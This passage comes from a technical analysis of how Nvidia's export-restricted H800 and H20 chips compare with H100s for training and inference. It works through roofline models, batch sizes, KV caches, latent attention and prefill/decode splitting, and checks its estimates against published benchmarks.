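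An H800 trains more slowly than an H100 when the developer can't hide NVLink transfers behind computation. Its NVLink takes 2.25 times as long to move the same data (400 GB/s against 900 GB/s). If an H100 spends a share *x* of each training step waiting for NVLink, the same step takes 1 + 1.25*x* times as long on an H800, so an H800 counts as 1 ÷ (1 + 1.25*x*) H100s. This factor is 1.00 with no waiting, 0.89 if the H100 waits for 10% of the step, and 0.80 if it waits for 20%. DeepSeek got the waiting close to zero, but a lab using standard software and a lot of tensor parallelism might not.

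### Why H100 runs make a poor comparison

Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on H100s, reveals almost nothing about the H800's factor because the two models require very different amounts of computation per token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares Llama's 30.84 million H100-hours with 2.788 million H800-hours for all stages of V3, an 11-fold gap. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so it requires 2,448 billion operations per token, compared with V3's 250 billion. This 9.8-fold difference accounts for most of the gap in hours.

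MFU removes the difference in model size, and V3's 38.9% is within Llama's range of 38–43%. Two differences favour V3. It could run most of its work in the faster FP8 mode, while Llama trained in 16-bit arithmetic, and Llama ran on far more chips. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which is harder to run efficiently than a model like Llama. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

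Nvidia's own test is a much closer comparison, since it also used V3 in FP8, on 1,024 H100s. Each H100 processed 1,412 tokens per second, 8% fewer than DeepSeek's H800s. The H800 is no better than the H100 in any relevant respect, so the difference must come from the software and the set-up. DeepSeek wrote its software for one model on one cluster, while Nvidia used a general-purpose system (with DeepSeek's open-source communication library) and artificially evened out the load on the experts.

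There is still no clean measurement of the two chips running identical software. The evidence supports a factor of about 1.00 for a developer as capable as DeepSeek, and a lower factor for a less capable developer.

### Matching the cluster with H20s

At 0.15 H100e each, the number of H20s that would match DeepSeek's cluster is:

2,048 × 989 ÷ 148 = about 13,700

That is about 1,710 eight-chip servers instead of 256. This assumes the H20s would have the same MFU as the H800s, though there are reasonable arguments for both a lower and a higher figure. The table shows how much this assumption matters, using an MFU of 38.9% for the H800s and peak 16-bit performance throughout.

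| MFU of the H20s | H20s needed | Factor per H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17,800 | 0.12 |
| 38.9% | 13,700 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 10,700 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 8,900 | 0.23 |

The argument for a lower MFU is that 13,700 chips are harder to coordinate than 2,048. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* makes a more general version of this argument, in reply to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had suggested that China could simply use four or ten times as many chips. The article compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each, one with 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other with about 7 million mostly weak ones, including many H20s. It argues that the second country couldn't train frontier models, because weak chips have to communicate more often over links that are far slower than memory, and eventually adding more chips no longer helps.

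*MegaScale-MoE* reports that when ByteDance raised the number of H800s from 240 to 1,440 and kept the batch (the amount of data per step) the same, MFU fell from 32.5% to 27.9%, a loss of 14%. Each pipeline had less data to process, so the bubbles took up more of the step. Training was 5.2 times as fast with six times as many chips. An H20 cluster would have a similar problem with bubbles if it had to keep DeepSeek's batch size, but a loss of that size would be far too small to rule the cluster out.

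Failures would also become more frequent. Zhao and colleagues note that the chance of a single fault stopping a run rises in proportion to the size of the system. If each chip caused one interruption every 50,000 hours and each interruption wasted 15 minutes, a run on 2,048 chips would stop about once a day and lose 1% of its time, while a run on 13,700 chips would stop about every three and a half hours and lose 7%. These rates are illustrative, and H20s might fail less often than H800s because they draw less power, but the loss would be noticeable.

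The argument for a higher MFU is that an H20 has so little arithmetic to keep supplied with data. Compared with the H100, it has about eight times as much memory, and eight times as much memory bandwidth, for each operation it can perform per second. Its NVLink speed per operation is 6.7 times the H100's and 15 times the H800's. *MegaScale-MoE* derives a formula for when communication within a mixture-of-experts layer can hide behind calculation:

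calculation time ÷ communication time ≈ 1.5 × the width of each expert × link bandwidth ÷ peak arithmetic speed

The ratio of computation time to communication time has to stay above 1. For a given model, it would be 15 times higher on H20s than on H800s as long as the traffic stays on NVLink. An H20 cluster wouldn't need most of DeepSeek's workarounds inside a server, and its extra memory would let developers split the model into fewer pieces.

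This weakens ChinaTalk's argument as applied to the H20. The weak chips in its example have to communicate more because they have less memory, but an H20 has more memory than an H100. ChinaTalk also warns that slow links can stop a model from learning properly. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the others before moving on, so slow links only delay the run. They can harm learning only in methods that let chips continue with outdated results. The two-layer network that DeepSeek used between servers can in theory connect 16,384 chips, enough for 13,700 H20s.

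### Measured training on H20s

The most direct evidence is another ByteDance test. *MegaScale-MoE* describes training Mixtral-8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model, separately on 32 H800s, 32 A100s and 32 H20s. MFU was highest on the H20s, which have the slowest arithmetic, and lowest on the H800s, which have the fastest, so an H20 was worth more than 0.15 of an H800 on this model. Some of the work in such a model, such as sorting tokens by expert, is limited by memory speed, so faster arithmetic doesn't shorten it. But failures and network delays hardly matter with only 32 chips, so the test supports the argument about the chip without settling the one about scale.

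Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, provides a larger but less clear case. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by its Ling team, describes pre-training Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 28.8 billion active parameters, on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of chip. The team labels the chips A to E without naming them. Device D has the peak speed and memory of an H100 or H800. Device E performs 147 trillion operations per second, has 96 gigabytes of memory and supports FP8, so it is very probably the H20.

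Ant Group puts the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan with device D, and at 5.08 million with a "lower-specification hardware system". Its table of hourly costs makes it possible to work backwards. At 27.5 yuan an hour, device D needed about 231,000 hours, which implies an MFU of 21%. The report doesn't say which devices made up the cheaper system, but each candidate can be tried in turn:

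| If the cheaper system used only | 16-bit peak (trillions) | Yuan per hour | Hours per trillion tokens | Implied MFU | Speed relative to device D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 370 | 7 | 726,000 | 18% | 0.32 |
| Device B | 120 | 4.5 | 1,129,000 | 35% | 0.20 |
| Device C | 312 | 10 | 508,000 | 30% | 0.45 |
| Device E (like the H20) | 147 | 5.64 | 901,000 | 36% | 0.26 |

If the system was all device E, an H20 delivered 0.26 of an H800 or H100 in large-scale pre-training, well above 0.15. But every row in the table implies a believable MFU, so we can't identify the device from the arithmetic. The Ling report's own table lists the devices in order of availability, with E last, so E is an unlikely choice for the whole system. The report is good evidence that a lab can train a large model on weaker chips, but it doesn't establish a conversion factor for the H20.

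For pre-training, 0.15 H100-equivalents per H20 remains a sensible central value. Small-scale evidence suggests a higher value, perhaps around 0.2, but a cluster of more than ten thousand chips would lose some of that advantage to pipeline bubbles and failures.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model generates many answers to a set of problems, a step called rollout. A program or another model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rollout is inference, much of it decode, and adjusting the weights is ordinary training. The H20's factor for the whole process therefore lies between its factors for pre-training and inference.

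A chip's H100-equivalent value for reinforcement learning depends on how much of the time goes to generation, and the measured shares vary widely. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more. For a task scored by another language model, *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for generation, 7% for scoring and 22% for training. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step, or 62%. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), measured 49% on its basic workload and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. Longer answers are one reason for high shares, because the model generates tokens one at a time but can train on all of them together.

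Tasks in which the model uses tools add another component to each training step. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, timed a model learning to fix software on 32 H800s. Generation took 54% of each step, training 23%, and setting up the software environments 15%. The setup runs on ordinary processors, so it takes equally long whichever AI chip the lab owns.

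Gao and colleagues also ran the generation stage on six H20s and on two H800s, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The results depended on the task:

- In a game with many short turns, the model mostly had to read a growing history, which is prefill work. The two H800s needed as little as 0.53 times as long as the six H20s, which makes an H20 worth 0.18 of an H800 (2 ÷ 6 × 0.53).
- In mathematics problems with long answers, most of the work was decode. The six H20s needed 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the two H800s, so an H20 was worth between 0.42 and 0.68.

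A model this small fits on one chip, so the H800's slower links should hardly matter and the same factors should roughly hold against an H100. Combining them with the training factor takes a weighted average of times, not of speeds. If an H800 spends a share *g* of its working time on generation, the H20's factor for the whole process is:

1 ÷ (*g* ÷ generation factor + (1 − *g*) ÷ training factor)

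With a training factor of 0.15, this gives:

| Share of time on generation | Prefill-heavy (0.18) | Decode-heavy, low (0.42) | Decode-heavy, high (0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Even when generation takes 70% of an H800's time and the H20 does it well, the H20 is worth only about a third of an H800 overall because it is slow at the training stage.

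How much this should affect an estimate of training capacity depends on how much reinforcement learning a lab does. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, which included reinforcement learning, took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax ran 512 H800s for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, for the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model. That is about fifty times what V3's post-training took, but less than a tenth of V3's total.

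A lab that owns both kinds of chip can do better than the table suggests by using the H20s for generation and the H800s for training. *StreamRL*, by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and the AI company StepFun, tested this with 32 H20s in one data centre and H800s in another. Throughput per unit of hardware cost was 1.23 to 1.31 times that of H800s alone. Sending the updated weights of a 72-billion-parameter model between the sites took under ten seconds, less than 2% of each round. Large jobs increasingly combine different chips across clusters in this way, according to *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026).

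When the work is divided this way, the slow training stage no longer lowers the H20's value, and each H20 counts as 0.18 to 0.68 H100s, its generation factor. An H20 is therefore worth more to a lab that also has H800s than to one that has only H20s.

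## Equivalence for inference: when memory bandwidth sets the speed

In inference, an H20 can be worth about 1.19 H100s for decode, the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, but it is worth only about 0.15 for prefill, the ratio of their arithmetic speeds. Most real workloads fall between these limits.

### The roofline model

Both limits come from the roofline model, which the computer scientists Williams, Waterman and Patterson described in 2009. It treats a chip as doing two things, reading from memory and calculating. The two can happen at the same time, so a job takes as long as the slower one:

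time = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak speed)

The slower one depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs per byte read. Reading and calculating take equally long when the intensity equals the chip's ridge point:

ridge point = peak speed ÷ memory bandwidth

At 8-bit precision the ridge points are:

- H100: 1,979 ÷ 3.35 = 591 operations per byte
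- H20: 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations per byte

Below 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is 19% faster than the H100. Between 74 and 591, compute limits the H20 while memory bandwidth still limits the H100, so the H20's factor falls from 1.19 to 0.15. Above 591, compute limits both chips, and the H20 is 85% slower.

The H20's low ridge point narrows the range in which memory is the limit, because the chip reaches its compute limit at a lower arithmetic intensity than an H100 does. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives the same ridge points but incorrectly describes the H20's as widening that range. The H20 is good at decode because it has plenty of bandwidth.

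### The effect of batch size

A server normally decodes for many users at once. At each step it reads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives the batch size at which calculating takes as long as reading. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, each weight needs two operations per request, so:

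threshold batch = bytes per weight × ridge point ÷ 2

With 8-bit weights, the threshold is 37 requests on the H20 and 295 on the H100. The thresholds are the same at 16 bits, because the weights take up twice as many bytes and the chip calculates half as fast.

Between these two batch sizes, the H20's factor is about 44 divided by the batch size:

| Requests in the batch | H20's factor in decode |
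|---|---|
| 37 or fewer | 1.19 |
| 44 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 0.35 |
| 295 or more | 0.15 |

This works against the H20, because operators use large batches to make inference cheap. Schreiber, in *Inference Performance from First Principles*, describes the goal as the highest total output that still gives each user an acceptable speed. An operator with H100s can keep adding requests to a batch long after an H20 would have reached its compute limit.

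In prefill, the number of tokens in the prompt acts as the batch size, so a single 1,000-token prompt is well past both thresholds. Liu estimates that sixteen H20s running at half their peak speed would need at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,192-token prompt for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, compared with 38 milliseconds for sixteen H100s.

The same calculation gives two limits for each of the other chips. The A800's figures use its 8-bit integer speed.

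| Chip | Ridge point | Threshold batch | Bandwidth-limited decode | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 591 | 295 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H800 | 591 | 295 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 74 | 37 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| A800 | 312 | 156 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| H200 | 412 | 206 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

The H800's figures leave out its slower NVLink.

### The KV cache and memory capacity

During decode, a chip reads the KV cache as well as the weights. The cache stores intermediate results for each token so that the server doesn't have to recalculate the earlier part of a conversation for every new token. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the chip reads per request.

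*How fast can an LLM go*, a worked guide to these calculations, gives the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as 164 kilobytes per token in 8 bits. With no cache to read, this model would become arithmetic-limited on an H20 at a batch of 37 requests. The threshold rises to 41 requests at 1,536 tokens per request and 84 at 8,192 tokens. Beyond about 14,600 tokens there is no threshold, because each added request adds more reading time than calculating time. Long conversations therefore favour the H20, at least with the kind of attention this model uses.

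The cache also has to fit in memory, so the H20's extra 16 gigabytes can help more than its higher bandwidth. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 69 gigabytes, leaving about 27 on an H20 and 11 on an H100. That is enough for 19 requests of 8,192 tokens on the H20 and 7 on the H100. Each step takes almost the same time on both, so the H20 produces about 2.7 times as many tokens per second. This exceeds the 1.19 limit because that limit assumes equal batches, and a chip with less memory can't always run as large a batch.

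This is an extreme case, because the model nearly fills an H100. When the model is spread over eight chips of either type, the H20s have only 22% more free memory than the H100s. But larger models can cause the same problem. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so they fit in a server with eight H20s (768 gigabytes) but not in one with eight H100s (640 gigabytes).

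### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch to become arithmetic-limited. Each token uses only a few experts, but the tokens in a batch use different ones, and the chips have to read every expert that any token needs. Liu gives the expected share of experts read, if tokens choose evenly:

share = 1 − (1 − experts per token ÷ total experts)^batch

DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to 8 of its 256 experts, so a batch of 64 requests uses about 87% of the experts. The chips then read nearly all 671 billion weights but calculate with only 37 billion per token. This raises the batch size at which compute, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the H20 from 37 requests to 670, a factor of about 18. Counting the arithmetic for attention at a context of 8,192 tokens lowers that threshold to about 225.

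Liu analyzes a DeepSeek-type model running on sixteen H20s, with 64 requests of 8,192 tokens each. Reading memory takes 19.7 milliseconds per step and arithmetic takes 3.0, so the H20's slow arithmetic hardly matters. This layout can hold only about 70 requests because every chip stores a full copy of the KV cache. Liu concludes that memory fills up before arithmetic can become the limit.

That conclusion depends on the layout. If each chip instead handles attention for its own share of the requests, the same sixteen chips can hold about 644 of them. If we count only memory and arithmetic, Liu's figures imply that arithmetic becomes the limit at around 390 requests, but by that point the network between the two servers would be slower still. DeepSeek uses this layout for decode.

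### "20% faster than the H100"

In November 2023, Patel and colleagues made the best-known claim about the H20, that it is over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. Nvidia had samples of the chip then but had not begun mass production, so the figure was probably calculated from specifications. The H20's higher memory bandwidth alone would make it 19% faster. The claim is therefore reasonable for decode when the batch is small enough that bandwidth limits speed, but wrong for prefill.

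*Ban the H20*, a later guest post by Somala on ChinaTalk, still specifies "low batch sizes" when it credits the H20 with 20% higher peak tokens per second and 25% lower delay between tokens than the H100. The second figure is harder to explain, since the H20's 19% higher bandwidth would shorten the delay by only 16%.

Other policy writing left the condition out. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued for an immediate block on H20 shipments in *The H20 Problem*, which called the chip "already 20% faster than the H100" for inference tasks. A letter of 18 July 2025 from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites the paper, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*. According to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*, twenty former officials and experts warned the Commerce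 Department that the H20 outperformed even the H100 in inference.

The House committee's main comparison, with Huawei's chips, was safer. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that the H20 beats anything Huawei can make, particularly in memory. The same article notes that an H100 can be up to 6.69 times as fast as an H20 in AI number formats. That figure and the 20% are both correct, but they apply to different stages of inference.

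### Requests that mix prefill and decode

Almost every request involves both stages, so an overall factor has to combine them. Suppose an H100 spends a share *x* of its working time on prefill. An H20 takes 6.69 times as long over that part and 0.84 times as long over the rest, so:

H20 factor = 1 ÷ (6.69*x* + 0.84(1 − *x*))

| Share of H100 time on prefill | H20's factor | Share of H20 time on prefill |
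|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.19 | 0% |
| 3% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.89 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.27 | 89% |
| 100% | 0.15 | 100% |

The H20 and H100 perform equally when prefill takes just under 3% of the H100's time. The threshold is this low because the H20 is so slow at prefill.

The last column matters when the only data come from H20s. If *y* is the share of an H20's time that goes to prefill, the factor is 0.15*y* + 1.19(1 − *y*). Confusing this with the share of an H100's time can cause a large error, since a prefill share of 20% gives a factor of 0.50 if measured on H100s and 0.99 if measured on H20s.

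The formula assumes that memory bandwidth limits all decode and arithmetic limits all prefill, and that the chip does the two separately. An example in *How fast can an LLM go* shows how much these assumptions matter. Two H100s run the 70-billion-parameter model for 64 users, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. Prefill takes 2.3 seconds and decode 13.1 seconds, so *x* is 15%. The table compares the two H100s with two H20s on the same job, using peak speeds throughout.

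| Assumption | Two H100s | Two H20s | H20's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | 15.4 s | 26.6 s | 0.58 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in decode | 15.4 s | 31.5 s | 0.49 |
| Also overlapping prefill with decode | 13.1 s | 31.5 s | 0.42 |

The second row is lower because an H20 running this model with 64 requests is no longer limited by memory bandwidth. The third row accounts for chunked prefill, which most serving software now uses. The software splits prompts into pieces and processes them alongside ongoing decode, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. In this example, an H100 has enough idle arithmetic capacity to process all the prefill without adding time, but an H20 has none.

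Speculative decoding has a similar effect. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them at once, so the large model does more calculation for each byte of weights it reads. If it checks four tokens per request, the H20 becomes arithmetic-limited at about 9 requests instead of 37.

The formula also leaves out delays unrelated to memory or arithmetic. When Liu's sixteen H20s serve a single request, each token takes at least 4.9 milliseconds, of which 4.0 are fixed delays in exchanging data between chips and only 0.6 is spent reading the weights. H100s would have almost the same delays, so the H20's 19% advantage would shrink to about 2%.

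### Latent attention

DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention, which changes a chip's H100-equivalent even for decode. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads. In grouped-query attention, a common design, each group of heads shares one set of cached results. Latent attention goes further and compresses the cache into one short list of numbers per token, which all the heads use, so the chip reads less data but does far more calculation with each byte.

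*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a report on a model from StepFun, puts attention in DeepSeek-V3 at about 512 operations per byte of cache at 8-bit precision, compared with 32 in Qwen3-235B, which uses grouped-query attention. The H20's ridge point is 74 operations per byte, so bandwidth limits Qwen3's attention on an H20, while arithmetic heavily limits DeepSeek's. An H100 has enough arithmetic for both.

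In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) measured this on an H800 and an H20-3e, a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. They timed attention alone in 16-bit arithmetic, for 128 requests of 8,192 tokens. Speeds are in thousands of tokens per second.

| Attention design | Heads on the chip | H800 | H20-3e | H20-3e ÷ H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | all 128 | 261 | 47 | 0.18 |
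| Grouped-query | all 128 | 75 | 101 | 1.35 |
| Latent | 16 | 313 | 95 | 0.31 |
| Grouped-query | 16 | 558 | 742 | 1.33 |

The results are close to the roofline model's predictions when all the heads are on one chip, but the third row is further off. When eight chips share the heads, each does an eighth of the calculation but still reads the whole compressed cache, so the intensity falls to about 30 operations per byte. That is just below the H20-3e's 16-bit ridge point of 31, and the chip should have been much faster.

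Software explains at least part of the gap. Dege, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *FlashMLA-ETAP* that the relevant instruction on Hopper chips processes at least 64 rows at a time, so with 16 heads, three quarters of the rows are padding. An H800 has more spare computing capacity to absorb this waste than an H20 does. On an H20, which can perform up to 148 trillion operations per second, DeepSeek's standard program reached only 32 trillion. Dege and colleagues raised this to 89 trillion by rearranging the calculation so that the long context filled the rows instead of the heads.

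Dege and colleagues attribute the remaining limit on speed to arithmetic, which is doubtful. At about 30 operations per byte, performing 89 trillion operations per second requires reading roughly 2.9 terabytes per second. That is 74% of the H20's memory bandwidth, while the chip was using only 60% of its arithmetic capacity. Latent attention clearly makes arithmetic the limit on an H20 when one chip handles all the attention heads, but this is much less clear when eight chips share them.

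Attention is only part of decode. The figures in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* also cover the rest of each model, so they give a factor for the whole stage:

| Model | Attention design | 8,000-token context | 32,000-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Step-3 | multi-matrix factorisation | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | grouped-query | 0.76 | 1.03 |

These factors assume ideal hardware use and batches so large that reading the weights adds almost no time per token. The Step-3 report warns that, for models with as many small experts as DeepSeek-V3, the non-attention part could cost two or three times as much on an H800 in practice. Tripling that cost would raise DeepSeek-V3's factor at 8,000 tokens to about 0.23.

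An H20 serving DeepSeek's models can be worth anything from about 0.17 to over 1 H100 in decode, depending on how the operator sets up the servers. The low figure for DeepSeek-V3 differs from Liu's analysis, in which memory was the limit on the same kind of model, because the two assume different setups. Liu's main case splits the attention heads over sixteen chips and serves only 64 requests, while the Step-3 figures keep the heads together and assume very large batches.

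Somala argues that latent attention makes short and medium contexts more limited by arithmetic, but that long ones stay limited by memory, which would preserve the H20's advantage there. Long contexts do stay memory-limited on the H100, but only narrowly, since 512 operations per byte is below its ridge point of 591. They don't on an H20 that handles all the heads, because a longer cache increases reading and calculation in the same proportion. DeepSeek-V3's factor is the same at 32,000 tokens as at 8,000.

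Developers can also adapt a model to the chip. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) notes that the same weights can be used in different calculations, some of which read more from memory and do less arithmetic. Meng and Pan modified DeepSeek-V3.1 so that it could also run with grouped-query attention, which raised output on eight H20-3e chips by 22–35% at equal batch sizes. The modified model scored almost the same on eight standard tests but was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

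### Prompt caching

Prompt caching helps the H20 by removing much of the prefill. If a new prompt begins with text the server has already processed, such as a long document or the earlier turns of a conversation, the server can load the stored KV cache and process only the new part.

Caching matters most for AI agents, which call the model repeatedly with a growing history. SemiAnalysis released a dataset of agent workloads in which the cache supplied over 95% of prompt tokens. If prefill would take half of an H100's time without caching, an H20 is worth 0.27 H100s. If caching then removes 95% of the prefill work, prefill's share of the H100's time falls to under 5% and the H20 is worth 0.90 H100s.

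The real gain is probably smaller. Each new token still has to attend to the whole stored history, so when the history is long, avoiding 95% of the tokens saves less than 95% of the arithmetic. Agents also create new prefill work. Schreiber observes that tool use and document retrieval add large amounts of text that the model must read before answering, and suggests this is why developers are paying attention to prefill speed again. The H20's value for agents depends on how much of that text is new.

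### Prefill and decode on separate chips

An operator with both kinds of chip can avoid using H20s for prefill. The other chips process the prompts and send the KV cache over the network to the H20s, which generate the answers. Serving companies already split the work this way between identical chips because it stops the two stages from interfering with each other.

With H100s on prefill and H20s on decode, both groups stay busy when:

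H20s per H100 = 0.84 × (1 − *x*) ÷ *x*

If prefill takes 20% of an H100's time, one H100 doing only prefill can supply about 3.4 H20s doing decode. In the ideal case, this group does the work of 5 H100s, compared with 2.7 if every chip handled its own prefill and decode.

The best evidence on H20s is *Prefill-as-a-Service*. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, compares 96 H20s with a mixed fleet of 32 H200s and 64 H20s. The model had a trillion parameters, the prompts averaged 27,000 tokens and the answers were 1,024 tokens long. The throughput figures come from a mathematical model that uses measured speeds:

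| Fleet | Requests per second |
|---|---|
| 96 H20s | 2.11 |
| H200s do all prefill, H20s do all decode | 2.45 |
| H200s take only the long prompts | 3.24 |

Strict separation gained only 16%, because the H200s couldn't process prompts fast enough and the H20s sat idle much of the time. The better arrangement gained 54% by sending prompts of more than 19,400 tokens, about half of all prompts, to the H200s and the rest to the H20s. Much of that gain came from replacing a third of the H20s with more powerful chips. At equal cost, the gain was about 15%.

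The 0.15 limit looks too pessimistic when the faster chip spends much of prefill on fixed delays. In the all-H20 fleet, nine groups of eight chips together handled 2.11 prompts per second. In the strictly separated fleet, four groups of eight H200s together handled 2.45. An H20 was therefore worth 0.38 of an H200 in prefill, although it has only 0.15 of the arithmetic speed. The H200s were probably far from their peak, since they took 0.44 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt and only 0.72 seconds to process an 8,000-token one.

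The all-H20 fleet used three quarters of its chips for prefill. With *y* = 0.75, the formula gives an H20 factor of 0.41. Replacing the theoretical prefill ratio of 0.15 with the measured 0.38 raises the factor to 0.59, assuming an H100 would process prompts as fast as an H200.

A slow network can prevent this kind of split. Eight H200s processing 32,000-token prompts for MiniMax-M2.5, a model with grouped-query attention, produce about 60 gigabits of cache per second. Moonshot's model combines latent attention with layers whose cache doesn't grow with the prompt, and produces about 3 gigabits per second. The mixed fleet used 13 gigabits per second of a 100-gigabit link between two clusters. With an ordinary model, the two kinds of chip would need to share a much faster network.

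Even with a good network, the benefit depends on the workload. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) finds that splitting the stages between unlike chips helps only when it saves more time in decode than it takes to move the cache. *When Does Disaggregation Pay* (2026) simulated eight models on mixtures of Nvidia chips with a fixed hourly budget. Separating prefill from decode helped all eight when answers were a hundred times as long as prompts, but only four when the two were equally long.

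The H20 is unusually well suited to this arrangement. *Cronus* (2025) observes that cheaper chips usually have less memory and bandwidth as well as slower arithmetic, so they suit neither stage. The H20 falls short only in arithmetic speed. Huawei's chips are a more typical case, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes using the older Ascend 910B for prefill and the stronger 910C for decode to save money.

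Some developers divide the work even more finely. Step-3 can run attention on one kind of chip and the rest of each layer on another, so H20s could handle grouped-query attention while H800s do the heavier arithmetic. The chips must exchange data at every layer, which requires a fast network and careful timing. In simulations from *When Does Disaggregation Pay*, separating only attention from the rest of the layer never beat keeping them together, though none of the chips tested had the H20's combination of high bandwidth and weak arithmetic.

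To use its H20s only for decode, a country needs enough other chips for prefill. ChinaTalk's estimated ratio of nearly thirteen H20s for every H800 in China would suit a workload in which prefill takes about 6% of an H100's time. If prefill took a larger share, some H20s would have to do prefill too, unless other chips, such as Huawei's, handled the rest.

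## Measured inference speed and indices built from it

The roofline model leaves an H20 worth anywhere from 0.15 to 1.19 H100s for inference. Timing real chips can narrow that range, because a measurement includes the software, network delays and idle time that the model leaves out. The conversion itself is simple:

conversion factor = tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per H100 on the same job

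It is much harder to find two tests of the same job.

### What the two tests must share

A fair comparison uses the same model, precision, prompt and answer lengths, and speed per user, with equally up-to-date software. Changing any one of these can greatly change the conversion factor. Most of the clear examples come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, and involve newer chips than the capped ones.

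The choice of model matters partly because very large models strain older chips more. Nvidia reports that on InferenceX's coding-agent workload, GB300s deliver up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200s with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3, a bigger model from Moonshot AI. These are a vendor's best cases, and software explains some of the difference. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) notes that developers haven't focused on tuning Kimi K3 for Hopper chips such as the H200.

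Precision has a smaller effect. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a GB300 produced up to 65 times as many tokens as an H100 when both used FP8, and up to 100 times as many when the GB300 switched to FP4.

Prompt and answer lengths determine how the work divides between prefill and decode. In the RollArt tests, an H20's factor ranged from 0.18 to 0.68 depending on the task.

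The speed promised to each user affects a chip's throughput because it limits the batch size. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, an H200 handles 982 tokens per second when each user gets 50 per second, compared with a peak of 2,965 across all the set-ups tested. As the speed per user rises, throughput falls faster on some chips than on others. Patel and colleagues found that a GB200 in a 72-chip rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server at 60 tokens per second per user, but had almost no advantage at 130.

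This also explains why ratios as high as 65 or 100 are possible. Near its maximum speed per user, an H100 can serve very few users, so its throughput approaches zero and any ratio that divides by that throughput becomes very large. "Up to" figures usually come from that end of the curve.

Software can change a conversion factor even when the hardware stays the same. Between October 2025 and February 2026, throughput on the B200 doubled at some speeds with SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Over about the same period, throughput on the H200 did not change with Nvidia's serving software, which Patel and colleagues say was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. An analyst comparing the two chips with these programs could have got ratios that differed twofold, depending on the month.

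### DeepSeek on H800s, H100s and H20s

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size and design, are the best for comparing the capped chips because several organisations have published speeds for these models.

In an overview of its service at the start of March 2025, DeepSeek reported that each eight-chip H800 server averaged about 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill, or 14,800 output tokens per second during decode, over 24 hours. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second. The input figure includes the 56.3% of tokens whose results came from a cache. Without them, each server processed about 32,200 input tokens per second.

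The best H100 figures are in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, ran DeepSeek on 96 H100s, with separate servers for prefill and decode. With 2,000-token prompts, each prefill server processed 52,300 input tokens per second and each decode server generated 22,300 output tokens per second. A summary of the same work, *Deploying DeepSeek with SGLang*, gives 50,302 input tokens per second for prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

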